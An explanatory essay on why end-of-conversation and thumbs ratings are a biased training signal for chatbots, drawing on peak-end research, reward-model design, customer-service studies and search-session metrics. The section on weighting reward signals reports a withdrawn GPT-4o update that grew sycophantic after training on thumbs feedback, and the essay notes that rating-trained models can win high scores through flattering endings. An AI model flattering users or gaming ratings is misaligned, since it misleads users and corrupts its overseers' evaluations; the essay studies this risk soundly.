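# End-of-conversation ratings as a biased training signal for AI systems

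## How a conversation rating becomes a training signal

Companies that run chatbots ask users to rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, score a conversation when it ends, or answer a short survey later. Some companies use these ratings to train the next version of the system or to decide whether to release it. A rating of a whole conversation is a single judgment of an exchange that may have lasted half an hour. Psychologists have found that when people judge a past experience as a whole, they give heavy weight to its last moments and its most intense ones. A system trained on such ratings can therefore get high ratings by ending conversations well, even when much of what came before was poor.

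In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot to fix a formula in her household budget. Over the first nine exchanges, it reads the wrong column, proposes a formula that returns an error, proposes the same formula again and blames her spreadsheet program. It finds the mistake in the tenth exchange, supplies a working formula in the eleventh, and apologises, praises her patience and makes a joke in the twelfth. Relieved, she rates the conversation 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose she had also scored how she felt after each exchange from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good), giving −2 to each of the first nine, then +1, +3 and +4. Those scores add up to −10, an average of about −0.8.

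In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish instant utility, which is how good or bad an experience is at a given moment, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the person later judges the whole experience to have been. Plainer terms are momentary value and remembered value. The woman's notes record momentary value, and her rating of 5 reports remembered value.

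They also worked out what form the total should take if momentary value is what matters. If adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its value, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and swapping one part for a better part makes the whole better, then, given a continuity condition, the total must be a sum over time, ∫ v(u(t)) dt. Here u(t) is momentary value at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and is zero at the neutral point. The order of the moments doesn't affect the total, so her last exchange counts as one of twelve, wherever it falls. Her relief needs no extra weight, because the +4 already includes it. Dividing the total by the length gives the average, which makes conversations easier to compare but hides how long a bad one lasted: six exchanges at −2 and sixty at −2 have the same average.

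Remembered value roughly follows the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. Averaging the two predicts their overall verdict fairly well. In the spreadsheet conversation both are +4, so the rule predicts +4, although the conversation's average is −0.8. In the studies that Kahneman and colleagues reviewed, the peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with colonoscopy patients' overall ratings, while the length of the procedure correlated at 0.03. In another of those studies, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, once on its own and once followed by 30 seconds in slightly warmer water, and 69 percent preferred to repeat the longer trial. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) estimated the peak-end effect at r = 0.58 and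 found almost no effect of duration.

That is strong evidence about memory, but applying it to chatbots takes some care. Alaybek and colleagues also found that the plain average predicted people's verdicts about as well as the peak and the end did, so a developer cannot use the pooled figure to work out how far a particular rating strays from the average. Kahneman and colleagues warned that the early experiments involved short episodes and passive subjects, and never mixed pleasant moments with unpleasant ones. Chatbot users take an active part, and their feelings swing between annoyance and relief. Had the woman's worst moment been −5 instead of −2, it would have been her most intense moment, and the rule would have predicted −0.5. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found peak and end effects in everyday well-being reports from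 1,889 people, but the effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific.

### What users rate, and when

Thumbs feedback is an optional click on a single reply. When a user rates the newest reply, that reply is the ending, and the user has just read its last few lines, such as a closing summary, a compliment or an offer of further help. Some companies prompt users to rate single replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an app by the company Chai Research, on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The app requests a star rating for 5 percent of replies. The company chooses when to ask, but users can ignore the request.

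Turn ratings, which score a single reply or exchange, have a weakness unrelated to how conversations end. They can overrate bland, all-purpose answers that are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes this problem in a system built for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems. The developers paid crowdworkers to score candidate replies one at a time, found that they overrated such answers, and lowered those labels by hand.

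A conversation rating, one score for the whole exchange, can in principle catch such repetition, which is the main argument for collecting it. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that the quality of a conversation is more than the sum of its parts. They also cite older psychological work on the recency effect, the extra influence of the latest information on an overall judgment, which is stronger when people judge without delay. A rating box that appears at the close prompts an immediate judgment, so the ending may have extra influence on the score. The ending includes the last few exchanges, the goodbye, and whatever made the user stop, whether a solution or a loss of patience.

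A customer-satisfaction score comes from a short survey, often on a scale of 1 to 5, that may arrive minutes or days after a service contact. By then, the end of the experience can include a handover to a human agent, the closing message, and events outside the conversation, such as whether a refund arrived. The delay should make the final reply less influential, but it also means respondents can report little beyond how they remember the experience. The question is often about the company or the case, so a score of 2 may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

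### From the click to a changed model

When a user clicks thumbs up or down on a reply, the company first logs the rating, usually with much more of the conversation than that one reply. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the entire conversation associated with the feedback may be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the company's commercial products, describes a similar practice. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train on it. Somebody at the company then has to decide which parts of the conversation the rating applies to.

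Some conversations in the log also have no rating, because Alexa users could skip the score at the end by stopping the application. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* left these conversations out of the data for its reward model, so the model learned only from users who stayed until the end. The paper acknowledges that this introduced a significant bias, since the users who left without scoring had probably found the system very poor or lacking a feature they expected.

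Most pipelines then turn the logged ratings into a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs and whose scores train or steer another model. The Alexa team had 4,340 rated conversations and simply used each conversation's final score as the target for every reply in it. They chose the reward model g to minimise Σ_d Σ_t (g(h_t, a_t) − R_d)², where a_t is the system's reply at turn t of conversation d, h_t is the history before it, and R_d is the user's final score. In the spreadsheet conversation, this rule gives all twelve replies a target of 5, including the nine failures. More data reduces some of this error, because useless replies appear more often in conversations that end with a 2. The error persists if users regularly give high scores to conversations that go badly for a long time but recover well at the end, because the bad replies then keep getting high targets.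 The rule doesn't solve credit assignment, the problem of deciding which steps of a conversation to reinforce when the score covers the whole conversation.

Other teams have blended the two kinds of rating. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) describes a system, built for a competition called the ConvAI challenge, in which a reply that the user voted down got a reward of 0. An up-voted reply got 0.2 if the conversation ended with a score of 1 or 2, 0.8 if it ended with a 3 or 4, and 1.0 if it ended with a 5. This made sense because users in the data collection had to up-vote one candidate reply at every turn, even when all the candidates were incoherent, and the final score helped to discount those forced votes. But the same up-voted reply can get five times as much reward because of what happened after it.

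A label can also come from behaviour, without asking the user anything. One of the Chai team's methods labels every reply that the user answered as engaging and the last reply as not engaging. This may be defensible for a companion app, but in the spreadsheet conversation it would label nine wrong answers as engaging and the final one, which left the woman satisfied, as not engaging. One of the rewards in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the opposite bias. It goes to conversations in which the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one, on the reasoning that sentiment should improve as a conversation goes on. This reward favours happy endings by design, so the spreadsheet conversation would earn it.

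Direct preference training does not use a separate reward model. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred over the other, and adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. Side-by-side comparisons already provide these pairs, but for a single thumbs-up the developer must either pair the liked reply with a disliked one or use a variant of the method that accepts single good-or-bad labels. Training passes any distortion in the ratings directly into the chatbot's weights, with no reward model to inspect.

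Once developers have a reward model, they usually use it for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prompts the language model, rates its responses according to a set of reward signals, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Using the reward model only to choose among replies takes less compute. The Chai team drew several candidate replies for each message and sent the user the one the reward model scored highest, so the ratings changed what people saw without changing the chatbot's weights.

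User ratings are seldom the only signal. OpenAI also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its published rules for model behaviour, and stresses that the relative weighting shapes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply correcting the user's mistake scores 0.8 on a main reward signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a more agreeable reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a tenth of the weight, the correction scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.63. At three tenths, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65. The two are equal at one quarter. This shift can happen unintentionally, because adding a signal reduces the relative weight of the others. OpenAI gave much the same explanation for an update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that it withdrew within days in April 2025. It said that a new reward based on thumbs data, along with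 other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

The last step is the decision to release, before which OpenAI runs an A/B test that gives the candidate model to a small number of users and measures thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The same kind of feedback is therefore used both to train the model and to evaluate it. If users tend to give a thumbs up to replies that end with a compliment, a model that has learned to end with compliments will do well in the test, and the test will not show why.

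The Chai experiments have a similar circularity, with one partial check. The team trained reward models to predict whether users would carry on, then compared systems on mean conversation length, which rose by up to 70 percent. Reward models that beat the previous best on length went on to a second trial with at least 10,000 new users in each group. This trial tracked retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, over thirty days. Retention rose by more than 30 percent, so the gain extended to an outcome that the reward models had not learned from directly. Neither figure shows whether the conversations did the users any good.

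### What the rating is supposed to measure

A rating can only be biased relative to what it should have measured. For a conversation, that could be at least three things, and they can give different results for the same transcript.

One measure is the average of momentary value, by which the woman's rating of 5 is badly wrong. This measure suits a companion app or a game, where the experience is the product, better than it suits a tax question. Kahneman and colleagues confined their analysis to cases where a separate value judgment has already made experience the relevant criterion.

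Another is success at the task. She wanted a working formula and got one, so a high score is defensible even though the nine bad exchanges wasted her time. The ending deserves a lot of weight here because that is where the result appears. A developer can also often check success without asking anyone. This is harder for open-ended conversation, which may have no precise goal to check against.

The remaining candidate is the rating the user would give later, when she is calmer and knows more. Suppose she discovers in January that the formula skips every row she added after the conversation. She would now rate the conversation 2 instead of 5, and she could not have predicted this from her mood at the time or from the apparent success of the repair. A company might still settle for how she remembers the conversation when it ends, because there is evidence that people tend to choose again whatever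 they remember best. That supports using the memory to predict her behaviour, but it is a weak standard of what is good for her, since the cold-water volunteers also chose by memory and chose more pain.

Ending bias is the part of the ending's influence on a rating that the chosen measure of value does not justify, so its size depends on the measure. If the measure is the average of the woman's notes, most of the last exchanges' effect on her score is bias. If the measure is success at the task, the eleventh reply's influence is justified because it supplied the formula, but the influence of the apology and joke in the twelfth is bias because they fixed nothing.

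## What customer-service research found about endings

Companies were asking customers to rate service conversations long before they had chatbots, and researchers have compared some of those ratings with what happened in the conversations. Service calls resemble chatbot conversations more closely than colonoscopies or cold-water experiments do, because a call has a purpose, two participants and usually a stock goodbye. The studies disagree about whether a pleasant ending raises the rating, partly because they measured the ending in different ways.

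### Calls to a financial company

Verhoef, Antonides and de Hoog (2004), in *Service Encounters as a Sequence of Events*, studied 97 customer calls to a large European financial company in early 2001. The calls lasted about three and a half minutes on average and were mostly routine, such as arranging a transfer or checking a balance. An interviewer phoned each customer the same evening, at least an hour after the call, and asked them to rate how pleasant and how satisfying it had been on 5-point scales.

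The researchers had no way of asking callers how they felt from moment to moment, so they inferred it from the words. A judge cut each call at every change of speaker and picked out the words that best conveyed the emotional tone of each stretch. A published dictionary of emotional language supplied a pleasantness score for each word, from 1 to 3. The judge then grouped the stretches into events by topic, such as the greeting, the explanation of a problem and the goodbye, and the researchers averaged the scores within each event. They fitted this model:

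satisfaction = β₀ + β₁ · average + β₂ · highest + β₃ · lowest + β₄ · end + error

The first predictor is the mean score of a call's events, and the others are the scores of its most pleasant, least pleasant and last events. If people judged calls by their peaks and endings, the last three coefficients should all be positive. The mean had a coefficient of 0.90 and the most pleasant event 0.63, but both were significant at the 5 percent level only in one-sided tests. The least pleasant event had no detectable effect. The last event had a coefficient of −1.61, so more pleasant endings were associated with lower satisfaction. Endings varied little between calls, so a difference of one standard deviation (0.11) corresponds to about 0.18 points of satisfaction. An earlier version of the work, *Service Processes as a Sequence of Events* (2002), used 98 calls and reported a coefficient of −1.68 for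 the last event.

Verhoef and colleagues suggest several reasons for the negative coefficient. Call-centre staff are told to end calls pleasantly, and customers may discount pleasantness that they recognise as routine. Customers may also feel obliged to close politely and then, looking back, feel less satisfied. Many calls may also have ended with "goodbye" or "thanks for the service", which the dictionary scores as pleasant, so even a bad call could get a high end score. Finally, short calls contain few events, which makes the predictors overlap and the estimates unstable. When the researchers reran the model with ridge regression, which steadies estimates in such cases, the coefficient shrank to −0.62 but stayed negative.

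Part of the negative coefficient on the ending also comes from the model itself. The average already includes the last event, so if two calls have the same average and one ends more pleasantly, the rest of that call must have been worse. Suppose a call has three events, and customers care equally about the first two and not at all about the last. If the coefficient on the average is 0.90, the coefficient on the ending would be −0.30. That is much less negative than −1.61, but an irrelevant ending would still look harmful in this model.

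The explanation about stock phrases is the most convincing. The simple correlation between the end score and satisfaction was only −0.08, about what one would expect if the score measured politeness rather than feelings. Sentiment software run on the last message of a chat has the same problem. The result also depends on how the judge divided the calls, because none of the predictors had a significant effect when the researchers treated each change of speaker as a separate event. The 2002 version advised managers to be careful with happy endings, while the published version advises readers to interpret the finding with caution. That caution is reasonable because the study covered 97 calls at one company, which kept its angriest callers out of the study.

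### Chats with an airline

Written chats allow much larger samples. Ashtar, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Affect-as-Information*, used software to measure the sentiment of all 301,280 messages in 23,645 service chats. As expected, a more positive last message from the customer predicted higher satisfaction. The average tone of the customer's messages and the tone of the most positive one also helped to predict satisfaction, and including the tone of the employee's messages improved the prediction further.

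In an earlier analysis of the same airline chats, the customer's average tone explained 6.3 percent of the variation in satisfaction beyond basics such as response time and length. The customer's peak and last message together explained another 2.2 percent, and the employee's tone another 4.3 percent. Customers' survey answers on whether the chat had resolved their need, along with how those answers changed the effect of tone, explained a further 32.8 percent. Customers who answered no gave scores about 2.2 points lower on a 5-point scale, while a last employee message that was one point more positive on the software's scale went with a score about 0.1 points higher.

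The gap between 2.2 and 0.1 is probably larger than the true difference. Customers answered both questions straight after the chat, so a warm goodbye could have made them more willing to say that the airline had dealt with their problem. But only a very large effect of this kind could account for the whole gap.

Tone mattered more when the airline had not solved the problem. In those chats, a one-point improvement in the tone of the employee's last message was associated with a 4.2 percent rise in satisfaction, compared with 2.1 percent across all chats. The researchers think that customers who got what they came for already know how to judge the service, while those left in doubt rely on how the conversation felt. Their earlier analysis suggested that staff might do better to show warmth when they cannot solve the problem than to show it all the time. That is sensible advice for a company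 that wants high scores, but the same effect makes the scores less useful for finding failures, because a kind goodbye raises them most when the problem has not been solved.

The ending also tends to be one of the better parts of a service chat. Yom-Tov, Ashtar and colleagues (2018) found in *Customer Sentiment in Web-Based Service Interactions* that customers start out negative and become more positive as the chat goes on. The last moment is therefore often also the best, as in the spreadsheet example, and it is hard to tell from field data which of the two affected the rating.

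### Finding the moments that matter

The studies of the financial company and the airline had to decide in advance what counted as the end. Packard, Li and Berger (2024), in *When Language Matters*, used a method that estimates the effect of an employee's language at every point in a call. They began with 185 calls to a large online retailer, in which 130 employees took part. A word-counting program measured the share of warm words such as "happy" and of competent words such as "diagnose" in each turn. Customers rated the employee's helpfulness from 1 to 4 when the call finished. The basic model, called a functional regression, is

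yₙ = α + ∫₀¹ β(t) [Xₙ(t) − μ(t)] dt + εₙ

Here yₙ is the rating of call n, Xₙ(t) is the share of warm words at point t in that call, and μ(t) is the average share at that point across all calls. The researchers rescaled every call to run from 0 to 1, so t = 0.9 is nine tenths of the way through any call. The curve β(t) shows how much an unusually warm moment at point t raises or lowers the rating.

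Most employees use warm words in only some of their turns, so a single call gives a patchy curve. The researchers pooled the calls to estimate a smooth average curve and a few common ways that calls depart from it. One pattern might be extra warmth early on that fades later. They scored each call on how strongly it followed each pattern, then used an ordinary regression of the ratings on these scores to give each pattern a weight. Adding up the weighted patterns gives β(t).

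Warm words were associated with higher ratings in the opening and closing parts of the call but not in the middle. Competent words were associated with lower ratings at the start and higher ones in the middle, and were unrelated to ratings for most of the end. An eighth of the way into the call, β was about 0.5 for warm words and −0.3 for competent ones. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the type, length and severity of the call, whether two judges thought the employee had resolved the issue, and dozens of other features. A second set of 204 calls, to an American airline, gave similar curves for customers' willingness to recommend the airline.

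The same method suggests that employees got higher ratings when they asked questions between about 15 and 57 percent of the way through the retailer's calls, but that questions asked between 60 and 85 percent of the way through could lower ratings.

An employee may sound warm at the end because the call has gone well, and controls cannot fully rule that out. The researchers therefore ran experiments, several of them preregistered. One preregistration, *Naturalistic Test of When Language Matters Accounting for Stimulus Sampling* (2023), specified one main comparison, between five real transcripts from the retailer and versions of them with warmer wording in the first and last quarters. In the completed experiment, 686 online participants each read one transcript and rated how satisfied they would be with the employee. The warmer versions averaged 5.10 on a 7-point scale and the originals 4.61,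 a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The benefit did not differ detectably between the five conversations.

That experiment confirmed the prediction, but it changed the opening and the close together. Another experiment, with 603 participants, separated them by comparing all eight ways of making the start, middle and end of a short invented call either warm or competent. The warm–competent–warm version got the highest satisfaction. It scored above warm–competent–competent, which differs only at the close, so a warm ending had an effect of its own. It also scored above competent–competent–warm, so a warm ending did not make up for an opening that lacked warmth. In a final experiment with 154 participants, warm–competent–warm scored 5.74 and competent–warm–competent scored 5.06, although both scripts contained the same number of warm words.

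These participants were reading scripts and had no problem to solve, so tone may have affected their ratings more than it would in a real call. The closing quarter of a six-minute call lasts only about a minute and a half, and much of that may be spent confirming what the employee has done. The results are good evidence that the timing of warmth affects ratings, but they do not show that endings matter most, because the opening also mattered.

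### Bad endings and people who expect control

The experiments on warmth tested good endings, and a bad ending need not work the same way in reverse. Blečić and Kuester (2024), in *Which Moments Matter Most*, gave 302 American consumers a description of a restaurant visit in which the waiter was either very friendly or very unfriendly, at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. A second experiment, with 575 people, used a workplace first aid course and an instructor who answered a question very politely or very impolitely. Participants did an unrelated task before rating the experience, to keep the last thing they had read from dominating. Average satisfaction came out as follows:

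| Scenario | Rude at the start | Rude at the end | Friendly at the start | Friendly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 3.96 | 3.30 | 6.12 | 6.02 |
| First aid course | 4.55 | 3.91 | 5.83 | 6.13 |

Rudeness lowered satisfaction by about 0.65 points more when it came last. The timing of friendliness made no reliable difference in the restaurant. Blečić and Kuester conclude that managers should focus on preventing bad endings rather than staging happy ones. This fits the outcomes they focus on, which are intentions to return, evaluations of the service and willingness to recommend it. But satisfaction is closer to what a chatbot company collects, and on the first aid course it was significantly higher, by 0.30 points, when the friendly moment came last. They also cite a 2021 study by Harman and Porter in which the last interaction had the most influence on customers' engagement,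 whether it was good or bad, although the experiences in that study were good or bad throughout.

The extra weight of a bad ending depended on perceived control, the extent to which people believe they can influence what happens to them. In the first two experiments, the effect appeared only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about perceived control. In a third, 391 participants first recalled a situation in which they had either complete control or none, and then read about the rude instructor. Those who had recalled being in control rated the course 5.02 on average when the rudeness came first and 4.59 when it came last. Those who had recalled having no control rated it 4.72 and 4.73. Blečić and Kuester argue that people who expect to put things right lose the chance when the offence comes at the very end. However, the interaction between timing and control was significant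 only for willingness to recommend the course, not for evaluations of it.

If this explanation is right, a bad last reply from a chatbot may hurt less than a rude waiter does after the diner has paid, because the user can send another message unless they have hit a message limit. Blečić and Kuester also advise companies to add another point of contact after a bad ending, such as a request for feedback, so that the bad moment is no longer the last, but they did not test this advice. If it works, the rating request is part of the experience that the customer is rating.

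### What staff do when scores affect their pay

Human staff are a useful precedent for systems trained on ratings, because many companies reward or punish employees according to their satisfaction scores. The simplest way for employees to respond is to ask customers for a good score. Bain's *10s Are Good* takes its title from a repairman who, after fixing the writer's dishwasher, mentioned that a survey would follow and that "10s are good". Bain calls this survey begging and blames managers who link front-line pay to survey scores. American Banker's *When Bankers Lobby Customers for Praise, Customer Service Loses* criticises the same habit in banks.

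Asking customers for good ratings may not raise them. Jones, Taylor and Reynolds (2014), in *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, found that people whom an employee had asked for a positive evaluation reported lower satisfaction than people who had not been asked. The averages were 6.82 with the request and 7.23 without it on a 9-point scale, according to Dawn's *Resist temptation to ask customers for glowing reviews* (2014), which notes that participants had only imagined the encounter. The request also reduced people's intentions to buy again and to recommend the company, but only among those with a stronger belief that they control what happens to them, the same trait that made bad endings count for more in Blečić and Kuester's experiments. Staff could still gain by asking only the customers who already seem pleased.

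Other tactics change whose answers count. *An Egregious Case of Survey Begging*, by the customer-service consultancy Toister Solutions, describes a cashier who stamped the desired answer on receipts, and employees who filled in surveys themselves or got friends and family to do it. At one company that rewarded high scores, first-tier support staff quickly learned that they could transfer customers to the second tier, which presumably received the difficult surveys instead. Small changes like these can matter because few customers respond. Only 16 percent of customers in one set of Samsung's American support chats answered the feedback request at the end. Suppose sixteen of an employee's customers respond, twelve with a 5 and four with a 1, for an average of 4.0. If the employee had transferred two of the unhappy customers before the survey, the average would have been 4.4 without any improvement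 in service.

Companies often tell staff to end customer interactions positively, and Verhoef and colleagues cite industry guidance to this effect for call centres. The survey itself can also influence customers. *Mere Measurement "Plus"* reports a field experiment at a national chain, in which customers whose survey began by asking what had gone well spent 8.25 percent more over the following year than customers whose survey did not. This result concerns purchases rather than scores, but it shows that the wording of a feedback request can change how people behave afterwards.

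These accounts show that staff game scores, but apart from the experiments they are anecdotes, and they do not show how often staff do this or how much it changes the average score. More broadly, Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) warns that tying funding, licences or bonuses to immediate ratings can create perverse incentives in fields such as healthcare and education. It also argues that a steady 3 out of 5 can be more profitable than top marks when a service's real value lies in technical quality that surveys cannot capture. Patients can judge a doctor's manner on the day but often not the diagnosis, so a doctor whose bonus depends on ratings has a reason to work on her manner.

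### How large the effect is in practice

When staff end every call pleasantly, the effect of endings is also harder to measure. In the calls Verhoef and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of the end score was 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the least pleasant event. When almost every call ends the same way, the data contain little information about the effect of a different ending, and the true effect could be larger than the estimates suggest.

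The existing estimates are small and differ in sign. Pleasanter endings were associated with slightly lower satisfaction in the calls to the financial company and slightly higher satisfaction in the airline chats, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a 5-point scale for the differences described above. Results from the retailer's calls and the experiments based on them favour a warm close, but also a warm opening. These effects look much weaker than the one in Alaybek and colleagues' meta-analysis, though that one combines the peak with the end. At least in support work, whether the company solved the problem matters far more than how the conversation ended. The ending can distort a score most when the problem remains unsolved or the customer cannot tell whether it is solved, as is often the case for chatbot users.

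## What studies of search engines and chatbots found about endings

People often search several times, rephrasing their query until they find an answer or give up. Researchers call such a series a search session, and it works much like a conversation with a chatbot. Endings are easier to study in search sessions than in service calls, because a searcher can rate every query as well as the whole session. Researchers can then see which queries the overall rating follows most closely.

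### The last query and the most useful page

*Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study in which participants worked through complex search tasks, judged how useful the documents were, and rated their satisfaction with each query and with the session. Satisfaction with a query depended mainly on the clicked document that the participant found most useful. Satisfaction with the session was highly correlated with the most recent queries.

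Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, analysed laboratory searches with hierarchical linear models, a form of regression that allows for queries in the same session being related. The last query in a session again correlated most closely with satisfaction with the whole session. For a single query, the relevance of the top results mattered, but the usefulness of the pages people opened was a much better guide to satisfaction, whether averaged or taken at its maximum. So the evidence for a peak effect within a query is weaker than the 2018 result suggests.

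The 2019 study also found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session, which the researchers call an anchor or expectation effect. Ratings of a chatbot's replies may depend on the other replies in the same way. After several bad replies, a decent one might get a high rating because the user had stopped expecting much, or a low rating because she was already annoyed. Rating each reply separately would not remove the influence of order.

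These studies do not establish why the last query matters so much. People may simply remember it best. But people also tend to stop searching once they have what they need, so the last query often produced the answer. *Modelling Search and Session Effectiveness* (Wicaksono, 2020) cites a user study in which people became more likely to stop as they approached the number of useful pages they had expected to need. If this explains the last query's influence, much of that influence is justified when the session rating is meant to measure success, as with the eleventh reply in the spreadsheet conversation. A correlation between the last query and the session rating cannot show which explanation is right, because in ordinary searches the answer usually comes at the end.

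### Metrics that favour later queries

Search engineers often compare systems without asking anyone for a rating. They take recorded sessions, score the results of each query, and combine the scores with a formula meant to predict user satisfaction. Many of these formulas are based on the cascade hypothesis, which holds that people pay less attention to results further down the page and to queries later in the session. They therefore give later queries less weight, although the laboratory studies suggest that later queries should get more.

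Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Cascade or Recency*, combined the two ideas. Their recency-aware metrics keep the cascade hypothesis as a model of what users look at, and add a recency factor as a model of how satisfaction builds up. Chen, Dou and Mao (2024), in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation*, set out the formulas for both approaches. The older metric, session-based discounted cumulative gain, is

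sDCG = Σₘ Σₙ g(dₘ,ₙ) / [(1 + log_q m)(1 + log_r n)]

Here g(dₘ,ₙ) is the value of the result in position n for query m. The bases q and r control how quickly the weight falls for later queries and lower results, and a larger base makes the fall gentler. The recency-aware version, RS-DCG, multiplies each query's contribution by one more factor:

RS-DCG = Σₘ e^(−λ(M − m)) Σₙ g(dₘ,ₙ) / [(1 + log_q m)(1 + log_r n)]

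M is the number of queries in the session. The last query has a factor of 1, and each step back towards the start multiplies the factor by e^(−λ). A larger λ gives earlier queries less weight, and when λ is 0 the formula is the same as sDCG.

Suppose a man wants to know why his boiler is showing an error code. His first query returns nothing useful. His second returns one useful page, in second place, and his third returns useful pages in first and second place. Let each useful page be worth 0.5 and set both bases to 2, which halves the value of a page in second place. The three queries then score 0, 0.25 and 0.75 before weighting for their order. With λ = 1, the weights are as follows.

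| | First query | Second query | Third query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the results | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Weight in sDCG | 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Recency factor | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Weight in RS-DCG | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The session scores 0.42 on sDCG and 0.34 on RS-DCG. Because the two metrics use different scales, each score is better compared with that of the same session in reverse, where the best results come first and the last query finds nothing. The reversed session scores 0.88 on sDCG and 0.15 on RS-DCG. The older metric, sDCG, scores the session that began well more than twice as high as the one that ended well, and the recency-aware RS-DCG does the opposite. This reversal requires a fairly strong recency factor. With these settings, the third query outweighs the first only if λ is above about 0.47.

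Chen and colleagues tested both metrics on 994 sessions from a Chinese field study in which users had rated each session. They tuned the parameters on four fifths of the sessions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They also counted a page as relevant if the user had clicked on it, since clicks are usually all that a search company has. The rank correlation with satisfaction was 0.03 for sDCG and 0.35 for RS-DCG.

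Much of the gap between RS-DCG and sDCG has to do with session length. sDCG adds up value over the session, so a long session can score well because the user had to keep searching. When Chen and colleagues divided sDCG by the number of queries, its correlation rose to 0.31, although it still gave later queries less weight. RS-DCG already corrects partly for length. With the settings in the boiler example, its weights add up to 1 for a session of one query, 0.87 for two and 0.71 for three, while those of sDCG add up to 1, 1.5 and 1.89. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.35 for RS-DCG and 0.31 for sDCG divided by the number of queries, a modest advantage for recency.

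The results also suggest that searchers, unlike the colonoscopy patients, do not ignore duration. Each new query is extra work, and users in the field study took an average of 206 seconds to move from one query to the next. Chen and colleagues built a metric that penalises this effort by comparing a session with an ideal one in which every page the user needed came first. The metric has no recency factor, but its correlation with satisfaction was 0.36, slightly higher than that of the recency-aware metrics. A measure of wasted effort can therefore predict these ratings about as well as one that favours the ending.

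Giving more weight to the ending made the metric better at predicting what users said about a session, but worse at identifying which system had returned more of the pages they wanted. Chen and colleagues generated different sets of results for another 2,000 sessions and compared the metrics on pairs of sets for the same session. In 117,044 pairs, sDCG and RS-DCG ranked the two sets differently. sDCG matched a simple benchmark, the average precision of the queries, in 89 percent of these pairs, and RS-DCG matched it in 65 percent. Pairs that tied on precision counted as matches for both metrics. The benchmark is crude and relies on clicks.

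A developer could not simply borrow a value of λ for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that the balance between the cascade and recency effects varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task, and they recommend different parameters for different kinds of search. One chatbot may handle both a quick factual question and an afternoon of trip planning for the same user. Wicaksono also found that combining a query's position with its quality tracked session satisfaction better than using position alone, so a formula based only on the order of the queries will miss some of what people are rating.

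### Conversations about films

Recommendation dialogues are closer to chatbot use, because one party makes suggestions and the other accepts or rejects them. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) studied 40 conversations from ReDial, a public collection of 11,348 conversations about films. Both parties in ReDial were people, but the researchers treated the recommender as the system.

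The researchers hired 32 crowdworkers to rate the conversations, rather than asking the film seeker or the recommender, and had five workers judge each one. Each worker first scored three of the recommender's replies for relevance and interest, with the film seeker's next message in view. The worker then moved to a new page, without being able to go back, and scored the whole conversation, including an overall impression from 1 to 5 and a comment to justify it.

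A suggestion that the seeker accepted in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than earlier turns did. Siro and colleagues do not report the size of this effect, but some of their other results are consistent with it. They counted a conversation as efficient if the recommender met the seeker's interests within the first three exchanges. About 64 percent of the inefficient conversations still got a satisfactory rating, and workers' comments suggest that they forgave the extra turns as long as the seeker got a suitable film. Success in the last interaction was also the most common new theme in the comments, at 10.8 percent. One worker wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

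These results come from people judging transcripts, and people may judge their own conversations differently. A reader who isn't looking for a film gets through five bad suggestions in a few seconds, so the ratings cannot show how a user's frustration fades once something good turns up. The workers were also told to rely on evidence in the dialogue, and a seeker's acceptance is about the clearest evidence there is. They may have given the ending extra weight because it showed whether the recommender had succeeded, although agreeing to watch a film is not the same as enjoying it. The finding still matters to developers who pay annotators to score chatbot transcripts, because outside annotators may still give the ending more weight than other turns.

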